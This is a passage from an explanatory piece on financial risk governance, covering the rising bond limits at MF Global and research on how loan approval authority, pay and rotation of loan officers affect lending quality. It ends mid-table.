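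The trustee who liquidated the US brokerage described the early gains as "purely paper profits generating negligible cash", in findings published by SIPC, the body that protects customers of failed US brokers. According to Naked Capitalism's *The Real Bombshell in the MF Global Post Mortem* (2012), the financing ended two days before the bonds paid out, so MF Global would also have needed to fund them for those two days.

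### How the limit rose

Roseman recalled that MF Global held less than $500m of bonds from the weaker European countries when Corzine arrived in March 2010. That summer the two men agreed on a $1 billion limit without asking the board. By mid-September the holdings had reached $1.5 billion to $2 billion, and Roseman told Corzine that any further increase needed the directors' approval.

| Date | Total limit | Chief risk officer's advice |
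|---|---|---|
| June–July 2010 | $1bn | Roseman agreed, with a warning about default |
| September 2010 | $4bn | Roseman was increasingly worried about default and had begun to warn about cash |
| 8 November 2010 | $4.75bn | Roseman warned about both and presented stress scenarios |
| March 2011 | $5.8bn, then a separate $1bn for Belgium as well | His successor, Michael Stockman, supported the increase to $5.8bn |
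| June 2011 | $8.5bn | Stockman supported it if the firm had enough cash for a crisis |
| 11 August 2011 | No further growth | Stockman had opposed any increase and recommended hedging |

The March increase was meant to last only until the end of the month, when the limit for Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain was to fall to $5 billion. Before then, the board extended the higher limit to September. In June Corzine asked for $8.4 billion, and the directors approved separate limits, totaling $8.5 billion, for two groups of countries.

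JPMorgan's managers raised a limit after a breach, whereas Corzine generally asked for a higher limit before he reached the existing one. This was better procedure, but if a limit keeps rising ahead of the position, there are no breaches to prompt reports and awkward questions.

### What the risk officers told the directors

Roseman's first concern was default, and he pointed to credit default swap prices, which implied a higher risk than Corzine saw. When the holdings were $1 billion, he was not worried about cash because the firm could still fund the bonds or sell them. By late October, as the holdings approached $4 billion, he had become worried about cash too.

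At the November meeting he showed the directors how much cash MF Global might need if bond prices fell and lenders increased their haircuts, both for each country separately and for all countries and lenders at once. Some directors rejected the combined scenario as implausible. The board approved the increase on condition that it would review the limits early in 2011.

The combined scenario was more plausible than it may have seemed. The lenders could all see the same bond prices and MF Global's credit rating, so they had common reasons to ask for cash. Later that month, the rating agency S&P cut that rating to one notch above junk.

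By then Roseman's position had weakened. Corzine had hired a search firm in September to find a new chief risk officer. In November he told Roseman to report to Bradley Abelow, the chief operating officer, who had been his chief of staff when Corzine was governor of New Jersey. The House Financial Services Committee said Roseman had until then reported directly to the board, but Roseman testified that he reported to the chief executive and regularly gave presentations to directors. Corzine dismissed him in January 2011. The search had begun in the same month that Roseman took his warnings to the board. The timing alone can't prove that he was dismissed because of them, and he did not tell Congress that he was.

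When the limits came up for review, Stockman had been in the job for only a few weeks. In his memo to the board on 2 March, he called the trade a "unique opportunity". He gave little weight to default because market prices implied it was unlikely. But he also estimated that margin calls and higher haircuts could require between $297m and $761m, so the directors who voted for the increase had an estimate of the risk.

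In February Martin Glynn, a director, had warned Stockman, the new risk officer, that he would be "under tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits outside the core business to make up for weak earnings elsewhere.

In June Stockman made his support conditional on an assurance from the chief financial officer, Henri Steenkamp, that the firm had enough cash to meet a crisis. Steenkamp had no sound basis for giving that assurance, because MF Global's internal auditors found that same month that the firm's stress tests could not fully assess how much cash it needed.

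Stockman became more worried in July as markets worsened. In August he told the board that further falls in bond prices could require between $246 million and $930 million in cash. The portfolio had reached about $7.4 billion, four and a half times the firm's equity. The directors and Corzine thought hedging would cost too much, so the board stopped the portfolio from growing and waited for the bonds to mature.

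The House staff's conclusion that having Roseman report to Abelow had deprived the board of an independent assessment seems only partly right. Roseman presented his worst scenarios to the directors in person, and his successor, Stockman, who also reported to Abelow, gave them estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars. Roseman did not think the risks had been hidden. He blamed the governance of concentrated positions and resistance to certain stress scenarios. Roseman's removal may have had more effect on what Stockman was willing to recommend, since Stockman had read the minutes of the November meeting and knew who had objected.

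### Reputation, profits and approval

Corzine had spent 23 years at Goldman Sachs, where he rose from a bond trading desk to chairman, and then nine years as a senator and governor. MF Global's shares rose more than 12% the day after it announced his appointment. An S&P analyst thought the firm had become more credible, and staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw the appointment as a sign that the firm had "turned the corner on many fronts". The directors had hired Corzine for his reputation and had seen investors welcome the appointment, though this doesn't prove what the directors thought when they voted.

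His results at MF Global gave them much less reason to agree. The September increase followed a reported profit of $8.8m, but that was for the quarter to June 2010, before the repo strategy had properly begun. The firm announced a loss before each later vote: $38.7m three days before the November vote, a smaller loss a month before the March vote, and $81.2m for the year about two weeks before the June vote.

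The trades produced accounting income, and Roseman testified that their profitability was one reason for expanding them. But Louis Freeh, the former FBI director who served as trustee for the parent company, found that the strategy had produced no significant revenues, according to Treasury & Risk's *Corzine Blamed for MF Global Demise* (2013). The early profits seem to have mattered mostly because the rest of the firm was losing money. Each new loss made further immediate gains more attractive, which is the pressure Glynn had described.

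Corzine's reputation as a bond trader was a weaker reason to trust him with these trades than it seemed, because he did not fully understand how they were structured. The board had already raised the limit twice by December 2010, when the auditors at PwC advised MF Global to change how it valued its commitments to repurchase the bonds. According to PwC, Corzine complained that he would not have made the trades if he had known that marking these commitments to market could make the firm's profits volatile.

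Corzine's reputation and the firm's need for income therefore explain most of the increases. The increases met so little resistance afterwards because the board had approved them. Once the directors had agreed to $4.75 billion, a risk officer who objected to $4.5 billion was disagreeing with the board as well as with Corzine, and had no one above the board to appeal to.

### The defence that the bonds paid

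No government defaulted on the bonds MF Global held, and an investor who kept them to maturity got the money back. In October 2011 Corzine told analysts that the portfolio had realised no losses. On this view, he judged the bonds correctly, and the firm failed because it ran out of cash.

A regulator had required the US brokerage to hold more capital against the bonds, and this became widely known on 17 October. A week later the rating agency Moody's downgraded the firm, and the next day MF Global reported a quarterly loss of $191.6m. Lenders wanted more collateral and customers left. In the final week, the extra margin on the government bonds alone exceeded $200m. MF Global had estimated in an internal plan from mid-October that it could survive a month of severe stress, but it filed for bankruptcy seven days after the downgrade.

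The firm also used customers' money during that week, which contributed to a shortfall of about $1.6 billion. Freeh did not claim that Corzine had authorised or known about this, and much of the money has since been found, according to Fortune's *Report Corzine sowed the seeds of MF Global's destruction* (2013).

The defence is right about default, but the limit also had to protect the firm against running out of cash. Anyone who borrows to buy a bond needs enough cash to keep paying margin until the bond matures. Roseman had described almost exactly this danger a year earlier. The governments' eventual repayment also doesn't show that default was very unlikely in 2010.

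A stronger point in Corzine's favour is that MF Global might have failed without him. It had lost money in each of the three financial years before he took over, and cutting costs while waiting for interest rates to recover might not have saved it. Fox Business' *Trustee Pins MF Global Collapse on Corzine Strategy* reports that Freeh acknowledged the slow US recovery had contributed to the collapse. But a weak firm is less able to meet sudden cash calls on a large position, so MF Global's weakness is a better argument for changing the business than for an $8.5 billion limit.

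### When the person asking leads the firm

Four-eyes approval requires an approver who can refuse. MF Global's directors formally had that power, but refusing Corzine was risky because they had built the firm's recovery around him and could expect the share price to fall if he left. A desk head takes no comparable risk in turning down a trader's request.

Corzine apparently understood this. In June 2011 the directors asked to discuss the increase without management present. Stockman recorded that Corzine remarked, out of their hearing, that if they didn't think he was the "right guy" they should perhaps find someone else. A colleague told Stockman that Corzine said much the same to the directors in August. The second account is hearsay, and the directors may never have learned of the first remark. But if Corzine did say this to the board, he was asking it to treat its decision on the bond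 limit as a vote of confidence in him.

The board exercised some independent judgement. It met without the chief executive, attached conditions, and in August stopped the portfolio from growing. But by then the firm already held $7.4 billion of bonds that it could not cheaply hedge, so preventing further growth did little to reduce the danger.

Board approval also gave Corzine a defence. His spokesman dismissed Freeh's report as "Monday morning quarterbacking" and said that Corzine had begun to improve a loss-making business with board oversight, according to The Forward's *Jon Corzine Slammed in Report on Collapse of MF Global*. Freeh still sued Corzine, Abelow and Steenkamp in April 2013, alleging that they had failed to act in good faith, according to Treasury & Risk's *Corzine Sued by Trustee Over MF Global Failure* (2013).

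A board in this position needs a risk officer whom the chief executive cannot demote or dismiss without the board's consent. The November vote suggests that this protection is not enough, because the directors heard Roseman's warning and approved the increase anyway. They could also have attached a condition they could verify to each increase. In March, for example, they could have required MF Global to set aside $761m in cash, the top of Stockman's estimate, before using the new limit. If the firm could not find the money, the increase would have lapsed, and nobody would have had to tell Corzine that they no longer trusted him.

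## Loan approval by size: what changes when a decision moves up the hierarchy

JPMorgan's executives and MF Global's directors had to decide on requests for higher limits from people who knew the positions better than they did. Lenders face a milder version of this problem every day. The loan officer who meets a borrower usually knows more about that borrower than anyone else in the bank, but someone more senior decides if the loan is large.

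How much this matters depends on the kind of information involved. Hard information is facts that a bank can record and verify, such as audited accounts. Soft information is judgements that are hard to pass on, such as whether a borrower's managers are reliable. A credit committee can read the accounts as well as the loan officer can, but it will learn only part of what she thinks of the managers.

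### Which loans go to whom

Banks decide who can approve a loan based on its size, the borrower's risk rating, the collateral and the length of the loan. Size alone is a poor guide because a $1m unsecured loan to a struggling company may well be riskier than a $5m loan to a strong one with a building as collateral. A loan officer might have authority to lend $1m to a highly rated borrower with good collateral, $300,000 to the same borrower without collateral, and nothing to a borrower with a poor rating.

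Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, describe how a large multinational bank in Argentina handled loan approval by size in 1998. They had the credit files of all 424 of the bank's corporate borrowers, companies with annual sales above $50m. The bank had five levels of approval, with the loan officer at the bottom.

| Level | Borrowers | Average amount requested | Average credit score (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Approver works in the loan officer's branch |
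|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loan officer) | 113 | $6.1m | 1.06 | Same person |
| 2 | 158 | $17.2m | 1.09 | Always |
| 3 | 54 | $17.2m | 1.24 | For 17 of the 54 |
| 4 | 57 | $39.1m | 1.23 | Never |
| 5 | 42 | $37.0m | 1.88 | Never |

Levels 2 and 3 received requests of the same average size, but from different kinds of borrower. At level 3, 44% of borrowers were family companies and half fell below the bank's benchmark for their product market, compared with 7% and 10% at level 2. Loan officers could decide alone on requests averaging $6m largely because 77% of their borrowers had a guarantee from abroad.

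Under the bank's credit manual, 19 facts about the borrower and the loan determined the approval level before the loan officer began her investigation, so she had no say in it. This is a sensible precaution, because an officer who could choose the approver might keep loans she should not decide. The bank seems to have followed its manual, since Liberti and Mian applied the rules by hand and got the actual level for all 424 borrowers.

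### What European and German rules require

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes common rules for EU banks. Its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020), still in force in 2026, set out the internal governance a bank needs for granting and monitoring credit. In its answers to comments on the draft, the EBA (2020) explained that the guidelines also apply to an existing loan when its terms change, provided that, among other conditions, the change needs its own credit decision. Otherwise, a bank could approve a loan on cautious terms at a senior level and later let more junior staff relax them.

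The guidelines leave banks to choose how their credit committees vote. According to Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making*, an online reference page, a bank should specify the procedure, for example unanimity or a simple majority. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that each of three members misjudges one loan in five, independently of the others. The committee's errors would then be:

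| Voting rule | Bad loans approved | Good loans refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Simple majority | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Requiring a unanimous committee vote looks better in the bank's records than it is, because the records include defaults on loans the committee approved but not the good loans it refused.

Some banks also let the head of risk management veto a loan that others have approved. Under the guidelines, such a bank should consider giving vetoes to other risk staff, so that someone can veto a loan at every level below the management body. At the bank in Argentina, the two lowest levels decided 64% of cases, so a veto available only at the top would not have covered most cases.

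The consultation draft also provided for limits on the number of credit decisions made under delegated authority. A respondent in the EBA's *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* objected that the number of approvals follows the volume of business and that such limits would delay answers to corporate clients. The objection seems right. If the worry is that many small loans add up to a large risk, a limit on their total value deals with it more directly.

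In 2002, German supervisors adopted a rule that a riskier loan needs two votes in favour, one from the sales side and one from an independent credit department. If the two disagree, the bank must refuse the loan or pass it to a higher level. The rule applies segregation of duties to the assessment of the loan, so the person who wants the business cannot be the only one to judge it. One vote can be enough for loans that a bank classes as low-risk.

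From February to 10 May 2026, the EBA consulted on simplifying its credit risk framework, but its discussion paper contained only preliminary ideas (EBA, 2026).

### How a judgement gets lost on the way up

Suppose a family-owned packaging company asks the bank in Argentina for a mostly unsecured five-year loan of $15m. Its latest accounts show a weak profit. Under the manual, the loan goes to a level 3 approver, who works in another city.

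The loan officer visits the factory twice. She learns that profit fell because the company closed a production line for two months to install a new machine. The production manager has handled two such changes before, and he answers her awkward questions directly. She concludes that profits will recover as long as he stays.

She then enters 18 grades from 1 to 7 on the bank's form. For the professionalism of management she gives a 5, which means that the company has professionals in all key positions in operations and management, whereas a 4 means that it has them in most key positions. Her grade is accurate, but it doesn't record why she trusts the production manager, or that her forecast depends on one man.

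The file goes first to the level 2 officer, who works in the same branch as the loan officer. He knows that she rarely gives a 5, and he can ask her in person about this one. The level 3 approver can't easily do that, and he doesn't know how readily she gives a 5. In an earlier draft under the same title, Liberti and Mian (2006) add that the approver may have different qualities in mind than the loan officer did when he reads a grade, and that only she knows how strong the case for it is. By contrast, a return on assets of 3% means the same to everyone who reads the file.

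A little arithmetic shows what this does to the decision. Suppose the accounts suggest that the company is one point worse than average, and the officer's judgement suggests that it is one point better. Each has an error with a variance of 1, and the errors are independent. The best estimate weights each signal by one divided by its variance, so in the branch the two count equally:

0.5 × (–1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

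Now suppose that uncertainty about the officer's standards raises the variance of her grade to 4 for the distant approver. The weights become 80% and 20%:

0.8 × (–1) + 0.2 × (+1) = –0.6

The branch considers the company average, but the level 3 approver considers it clearly below average and cuts the loan to $9m. He has made no mistake given what he knows, and nothing in the file will show that information was lost.

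The loan officer may also try less hard, because she knows from the start that someone else will make the decision. If her judgement counts for only a fifth of the decision, a second visit to the factory may not seem worth the trouble. Her grade then becomes less reliable, and the approver is right to discount it further.

### How approvers in Argentina used judgements and accounts

Liberti and Mian tested whether distant approvers rely less on soft information. They compared the amount of credit each company received with two scores the bank calculated. The objective score came from financial ratios and company size, and the subjective score came from the loan officer's grades.

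In the simplest comparison, a subjective score one standard deviation higher went with about 50% more credit at levels 1 and 2, and the objective score had no separate effect. At levels 3 to 5, the subjective score had almost no effect, while an objective score one standard deviation higher went with more than twice as much credit.

These figures don't isolate the effect of moving a decision up the hierarchy, because the bank sent different companies to different levels. Larger companies may have more informative accounts, in which case a senior approver would rely on those accounts even if he sat next to the loan officer. Company size was also part of the objective score, and larger companies borrow more.

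Liberti and Mian dealt with this by using the manual's thresholds, since a company just over one of them could go to a higher level than a very similar company just under it. They allowed for the amount requested and the other facts in the manual, and for the possibility that each of these changed how useful the two scores were. This left mostly the effect of the jumps at the thresholds. They also compared only companies that the same loan officer had investigated, in case the bank gave the simpler borrowers to its best officers.

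The difference between levels remained. The effect of the subjective score on the logarithm of approved credit was 0.68 lower at the higher levels, and the effect of the objective score was 0.82 higher, but these estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the drop in the subjective score's effect runs from 0.07 to 1.29, so the true drop could be very small or very large. When Liberti and Mian also controlled for industry, size and profitability, the drop fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

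The two effects oppose each other for most borrowers. When the decision moves to a higher level, a company that is half a standard deviation above average on both scores loses 0.34 from the officer's grades and gains 0.41 from its accounts, so its credit rises by about 7%. A company that is half a standard deviation above average on the officer's grades but as far below average on its accounts loses on both, and its credit falls by about half. The hierarchy therefore matters most to companies like the packaging maker, whose accounts look worse than the business. A company that looks better on paper than it does to the loan officer should prefer the distant approver.

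The shift came abruptly at level 3, where some approvers worked elsewhere. Approvers at level 2 behaved much like loan officers. Liberti and Mian concluded that sharing a branch helps people understand each other's judgements. That is plausible, but the direct test is weak. It uses only the 54 companies at level 3. Approvers who worked elsewhere relied more on the objective score, but the drop in their use of the subjective score could have been due to chance.

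There is better evidence that the vaguest judgements lose the most influence as a decision moves up the hierarchy. Grades for management and competitive position lost much more of their effect at higher levels than grades for industry outlook or access to capital, which an approver can partly check against published figures. Even these results may understate the loss, because the researchers could measure only the judgements that fitted on the form. The story of the production manager, for example, would not have appeared in their data.

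Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or company profits between loans approved at high and low levels, so the evidence does not prove that the distant approvers made worse decisions. But this comparison is limited, because Argentina's severe economic crisis in 2001 ruined good and bad companies alike, and the files did not include rejected applicants.

### An extra manager in Indian bank branches

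A state-owned Indian bank with more than 2,000 branches offers clearer evidence on loan quality. The bank had three types of branch, each with more layers of management than the one below. It upgraded a branch when that branch's loans and deposits averaged more than a fixed amount over two years, and downgraded it when they averaged less. Roughly 500 branches changed type between 1999 and early 2006.

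The most useful comparison covers first-time personal borrowers with loans under 500,000 rupees, or about $11,000. A junior manager could approve these loans both before and after an upgrade, but after it a more senior manager worked above him and could overrule him. The approval limit stayed the same, and the bank did not send these loans to a higher level for being difficult.

| Loans under 500,000 rupees | Change with each added layer |
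|---|---|
| Total new lending | Down 9.9% |
| Number of new borrowers | Down 4.5% |
| Average loan | Down 5.4% |
| New debt at least 60 days late within a year | Up 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2% |
| Return on loans | Down 1.0 percentage point, from an average of 7.0% |

These changes are relative to branches that kept the same structure. They are smaller relative to other branches in the same district and quarter, which would have faced the same local downturns. On that comparison, lending fell by about 8%, late payment rose by 0.9 points and returns fell by 0.6 points. The upgraded branches had shown no sign of decline before the upgrade.

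These branches lent less but had more late payments. Caution alone would not explain this, because stricter lending should reduce late payments. Their loans also became more alike in size, as one would expect if managers had stopped distinguishing between borrowers who looked the same on paper.

Still, an upgrade changed more than the number of layers. It followed two years of strong business and brought new staff and larger customers, which may have led managers to pay less attention to small borrowers. Downgrades, which should have reversed the damage, brought no clear improvement overall, possibly because surplus managers stayed on for some time, as moving them was slow and expensive. Downgrades did seem to help where the bank upgraded another branch in the same district and so had somewhere to send these managers, though the evidence for this is weaker.

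Before an upgrade, the branch had to post applications for larger loans to a regional office or higher, and an answer took about two months, compared with ten days for a decision in the branch. After the upgrade, the new manager could approve some of these loans, and the chance that a branch made at least one in a given quarter rose by about a fifth. This fits the same explanation, since the decision had moved closer to the borrower. But the gains on larger loans did not make up for the losses on small ones. Across all personal lending in the upgraded branches, total volume did not clearly change, late payment rose by 1.3 percentage points and returns fell by 0.4 percentage points.

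Differences between the borrowers help reconcile the results from India and Argentina. The Argentine borrowers were large companies with audited accounts, so an approver who ignored the loan officer's opinion still had plenty of information. In India the average loan was $1,300, and when a first-time borrower asks for that amount, the junior manager's impression may be most of the information the bank has.

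### The case for deciding higher up

A loan officer who knows a borrower well can also become too close to it. She may come to like the owner, fear losing the account, or take a bribe. Soft information makes these problems easier to hide because nobody else can check it.

The Indian bank's experience suggests that this danger can outweigh the lost information. In a survey by Transparency International, the share of people who had paid a bribe for banking services ranged from 1.2% in West Bengal to 39.2% in Bihar. An added layer of management reduced returns most in the states with the least bribery. Its estimated effect reaches zero where about 26% of people report bribes, and in Bihar the extra layer would have raised returns by about one percentage point. The estimate fits a straight line to a few dozen states that also differ in wealth, education and much else, so the exact 26% figure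 means little. But the trend is credible, because a second manager makes it harder for the first to sell a loan.

A senior approver can also see risks that build up across branches, which no single branch can see. If 20 branches each lend $5m to suppliers of the same carmaker, every loan may be sound, but the bank has $100m at risk if that carmaker's sales fall. Head office has good reason to refuse a twenty-first loan, even if the loan officer thinks highly of the borrower. A mistake on a $50m loan also costs more than a mistake on a $1m loan, so it makes sense for the most experienced people to spend their time on the larger loans.

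To prevent concentration, head office needs only to cap lending to the carmaker's suppliers, which it can do without assessing any factory manager. Preventing corruption requires somebody outside the relationship who can check the evidence and refuse the loan. Neither purpose requires a distant committee to replace the loan officer's opinion of the borrower with its own. The bank will want the committee to do that for the largest loans, but it should then expect decisions that follow the accounts closely. It can reduce the loss of information by having the approver visit the company or question the loan officer directly.

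It may also help if the approver has dealt with the loan officer for years. Liberti and Mian found that distant approvers gave more weight to the judgements of officers who had been at the bank for at least seven years, but this is weak evidence because the result disappears when they use the median of six years as the cutoff. The reasoning is stronger than the evidence, because an approver who has read a hundred of an officer's files, and knows which of those borrowers later got into trouble, can judge how far to trust a 5 from her. An approver who knows only that her loans have been repaid so far has learned much less, since a five-year loan made in good times may not be tested until long after she has asked for a higher limit.

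## Loan officers given more authority, paid by volume or rotated

A bank that trusts a loan officer's judgement can let her decide more loans herself, so that her knowledge of the borrower isn't lost as it passes up the hierarchy. The effect on the quality of her lending is hard to study because banks that give officers more authority often also change their pay or their responsibility for bad loans. Researchers have found a few banks that changed mostly one of these things.

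### Higher approval limits in Italy and Argentina

Until 2005, every branch of a medium-sized regional bank in Italy could approve credit lines of up to €150,000, and headquarters decided on anything larger. The bank then doubled the limit at five branches. *Authority, Information, and Credit Terms* (Bellucci, Borisov and Zazzaro, 2023) follows 48 small-business credit lines that moved from headquarters to these branches and compares them with 220 lines of similar size that headquarters still managed for other branches.

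| Share of credit lines with collateral | 2004 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision moved to the branch | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Decision stayed at headquarters | 34% | 58% | +24 points |

Collateral became more common in both groups, but the increase was 14 percentage points smaller where the branch now decided. Interest rates rose by about the same amount in both. The officers' bonuses depended mainly on how the whole branch did, so officers had little to gain from any one loan.

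Bellucci and colleagues think that an officer who knows a borrower well needs less collateral. The effect was stronger for borrowers who had been with the bank for a long time or were close to the branch, which supports this view. But these are also the borrowers an officer would find it hardest to be strict with. Data on collateral and interest rates aren't enough to tell whether the officers were well informed or just lenient; that would require knowing which borrowers later defaulted. The five branches were also slightly larger than the others, but the effect was even stronger (21 to 22 points) when the researchers compared the 48 lines with smaller ones at the same branches.

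A foreign bank in Argentina gave some of its corporate loan officers more authority and less oversight between 1999 and 2001. *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information* (Liberti, 2018) found that these officers put in more effort and relied more on soft information than officers who received only part of the authority or none. The measure of effort came from surveys of the borrowing firms, according to an early version of the paper (Liberti, 2004). Customers may think more highly of an officer who can approve a loan on the spot, however hard she works, so the surveys may exaggerate the effect on effort. The evidence for greater use of soft information is stronger because it comes from the bank's credit approvals. If the bank gave authority to the officers it already trusted most, some of the difference may have existed before the change.

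### Personal responsibility at a Chinese state bank

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its state-owned banks prepared for foreign competition. In 2002 and 2003, one of them made individual loan officers responsible for the credit ratings they gave borrowers. Until then, a group of officers had produced each rating, branch executives had signed it, and no individual was responsible if it was wrong. Under the new rules, the loan officer signed the rating, and the bank could hold that officer liable for a bad loan based on an inaccurate rating.

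*The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) compares 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from 2004 to 2006. Ratings ran from 1 to 8, with 8 the safest. Hardly any borrower had a rating below 3 before the reform, so the table starts at 3.

| Rating | Repaid in full and on time, before | Repaid in full and on time, after |
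|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.1% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 61.7% | 100% |

Before the reform, borrowers rated 6 repaid on time less often than borrowers rated 3, and companies that had defaulted in the previous year tended to get slightly better ratings than similar companies that had not. After the reform, repayment was better at each step up the scale from 3. With the borrower's accounts and other characteristics held constant, one extra point was associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of full repayment, compared with no effect before the reform.

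The bank seems to have learned more about its borrowers after the reform, rather than just recording in its ratings what officers already knew. Qian and colleagues tested this with interest rates, which should reflect whatever the bank knew about a borrower. Like the ratings, interest rates predicted default only after the reform.

The study has no comparison group of banks that did not reform. The share of loans repaid on time rose from 54% to 87%, and a stronger economy must have contributed. But a boom should help borrowers at every rating, and would not obviously make a borrower rated 6 safer than one rated 3. The link between ratings and interest rates also strengthened more in the coastal provinces, where branches had better-trained staff and promotion depended more on repayment.

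Officers had a reason to take care. Among 299 of them, an officer whose repayment record was 20 percentage points better (one standard deviation) was about 23 points more likely to be promoted. Qian and colleagues had no data on demotions or dismissals. Fear of blame may also have made officers more cautious, since the average rating they gave fell slightly even though borrowers' finances had improved.

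A committee of senior branch officials still voted on each loan after the reform, which Qian and colleagues describe as a delegation of authority. The loan officers became accountable for their assessments but did not gain the power to approve loans, so the better ratings are stronger evidence that accountability helps than that authority does.

### Pay by volume

In January 2005, one of the largest US commercial banks cut fixed salaries by 20% for about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division and added a bonus based on a score. Half of the score depended on how many dollars an officer lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how quickly she decided. The other officers stayed on a fixed salary. An officer's group depended on which of two old personnel computer systems held her records. The assignment was not random, but in 2004 the two groups had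 received similar applications and made similar loans.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, found that the new pay scheme led to 31% more loans, and that the average loan was 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%. Within a year, 5.2% of the loans made under the scheme were at least 90 days late, compared with 4.2% of the other loans. Because officers also made more loans, the number of bad loans rose by more than the default rate:

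1.31 × 1.24 = 1.62, or about 62% more bad loans

If all the additional defaults came from the additional loans, about 8% of those loans defaulted, twice the usual rate. The exact figures deserve some caution because they changed between versions of the study. A 2012 draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, reported increases of 19% in loans, 14% in loan size and 28% in defaults.

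The bank wanted its officers to find new customers. According to the paper's abstract, they attracted new applications, but the paper's detailed tests show no significant rise in the number or quality of applications. Officers mostly approved more of the people who were applying anyway. They approved more money than the borrower had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for officers on a fixed salary.

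The approved loans looked as safe on paper as before, but officers now gave nearly twice as much weight to outside agencies' credit scores and very little to their own risk ratings. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked unfavourable soft information when an applicant's file looked good.

The bank had two safeguards against this. An officer lost her bonus if reviewers judged more than 5% of her approvals unsatisfactory, and each loan needed the agreement of a branch committee that included the branch manager, whose career depended on good credit decisions. Defaults still rose, probably because the reviewers and the manager had to rely on the officer for anything that wasn't in the file. The bank's risk division, which checked the results every month, reported at the start of 2006 that defaults were higher than expected. Management then put everyone back on a fixed salary.

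Loan officers paid by volume can still influence approvals when a bank takes away their judgement and relies on hard information alone. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied such a system in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*. Officers entered the borrower's data, and a cut-off score decided the outcome. When an application fell short, officers tried different entries until it passed. Loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default.

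Pay can also improve lending if it depends on how the loans perform. Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran an experiment in which loan officers in India made more than 14,000 decisions on loan applications under different pay contracts. One contract paid for every approval, another paid only when the borrower repaid, and the strictest also penalised the officer for defaults. Officers paid per approval made more loans of worse quality, while the strictest contract led officers to study applications more carefully and choose more profitable loans.

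The researchers used old applications whose outcomes they already knew, so they could pay officers without waiting for borrowers to repay. When they deferred the payment, the strict contract worked less well. A real bank has to defer it, because it doesn't yet know which loans are good. Some banks therefore combine pay for volume with penalties for poor results in the meantime. Behr, Drexler and colleagues found in *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* that officers in danger of losing their bonus under such a scheme put more effort into both finding new loans and monitoring existing ones. A cautious bank would want only the extra monitoring.

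### A successor who will read the file

A large multinational bank in Argentina recommended that no loan officer keep the same borrower for more than three years. Each officer proposed how much to lend to each of her companies, managed the relationship and rated the company's risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. She had a motive to hide bad news, since a downgrade might suggest that she had managed the borrower badly. An officer who had just taken over had no such motive, because finding a problem could only help her reputation.

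*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) compared loan officers' ratings of companies with other banks' ratings of the same companies, to separate changes in how an officer reported from changes in the borrower's health. During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, after allowing for the other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1. At the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to take over, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

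The officers who ended up keeping their borrowers changed their ratings in the same way, so expecting another officer to take over was enough to cause the change. Ratings that a computer calculated from verifiable facts showed no such pattern, so the borrowers themselves probably had not changed.

Nearly all the officers stayed at the bank for the seven years of the study, so the researchers could follow their careers. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies. If she didn't report the problem and her successor exposed it, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. An officer who won't be replaced for years may therefore do better to hide a problem, especially if the borrower might still recover. The Basel Committee's two-week holiday rule applies the same idea, that a replacement may expose hidden problems, on a smaller scale.

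Rotation also improved the bank's lending. In the study's published version (2010), Hertzberg and colleagues write that lending decisions became more sensitive to what officers reported.

The main drawback of rotation is that it may leave nobody clearly responsible for a loan. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that rotation disciplines officers when their successors can check their work against hard information. If the information is soft, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, and both may put in less effort. Rotation also breaks up useful working relationships. At the Chinese bank, an officer's ratings predicted repayment better the longer the officer had worked with the branch president who chaired the loan committee.

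### Honest mistakes about borrowers

Officers at the Argentine bank rated companies accurately just before a successor arrived, but those in the oldest quarter, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their ratings as rotation approached. Both results suggest that officers often knew more than they reported. Some of their optimism could still have been sincere, because an officer who visits a company every month may come to believe in it, and the prospect of being found out may then have made her look harder.

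The evidence on honest errors is thinner. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2019), in *Making sense of soft information*, looked for such errors at a large US credit union and linked them to weaker loans. They considered distraction as one source of error. At the US bank that experimented with volume pay, men and long-serving officers approved more applications and larger loans. Agarwal and Ben-David suggest that men compete harder and that long-serving officers worry less about their careers, but either group might also be more confident in its judgement. In a February 2014 version of their paper, they also found that the bad loans were more likely to date from the end of a month, which looks more like a rush to meet targets than a misreading of the borrower.

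Hidden information and honest error have different remedies. A successor will expose a problem that the previous officer hid, but rotation will not correct an error if both officers overrate the same kind of borrower.

### Why a loan officer's record is slow to inform

A new loan almost never defaults in its first weeks, because the borrower often makes the first payments out of the loan itself. Defaults come later, when the borrower loses a large customer or the economy weakens, and an officer can postpone them further by renewing the loan or lending more. The small-business loans at the US bank ran for five years, but the default rates from the experiment cover only the first 12 months.

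The delay before loans default makes officers look better if they are lending more each year. Suppose 1% of loans default in their first year, 4% in their second and 3% in their third. Two officers make loans of this quality, but one lends the same amount each year and the other doubles her lending every year.

| | Steady officer | Growing officer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made in years 1, 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 50, 100, 200 |
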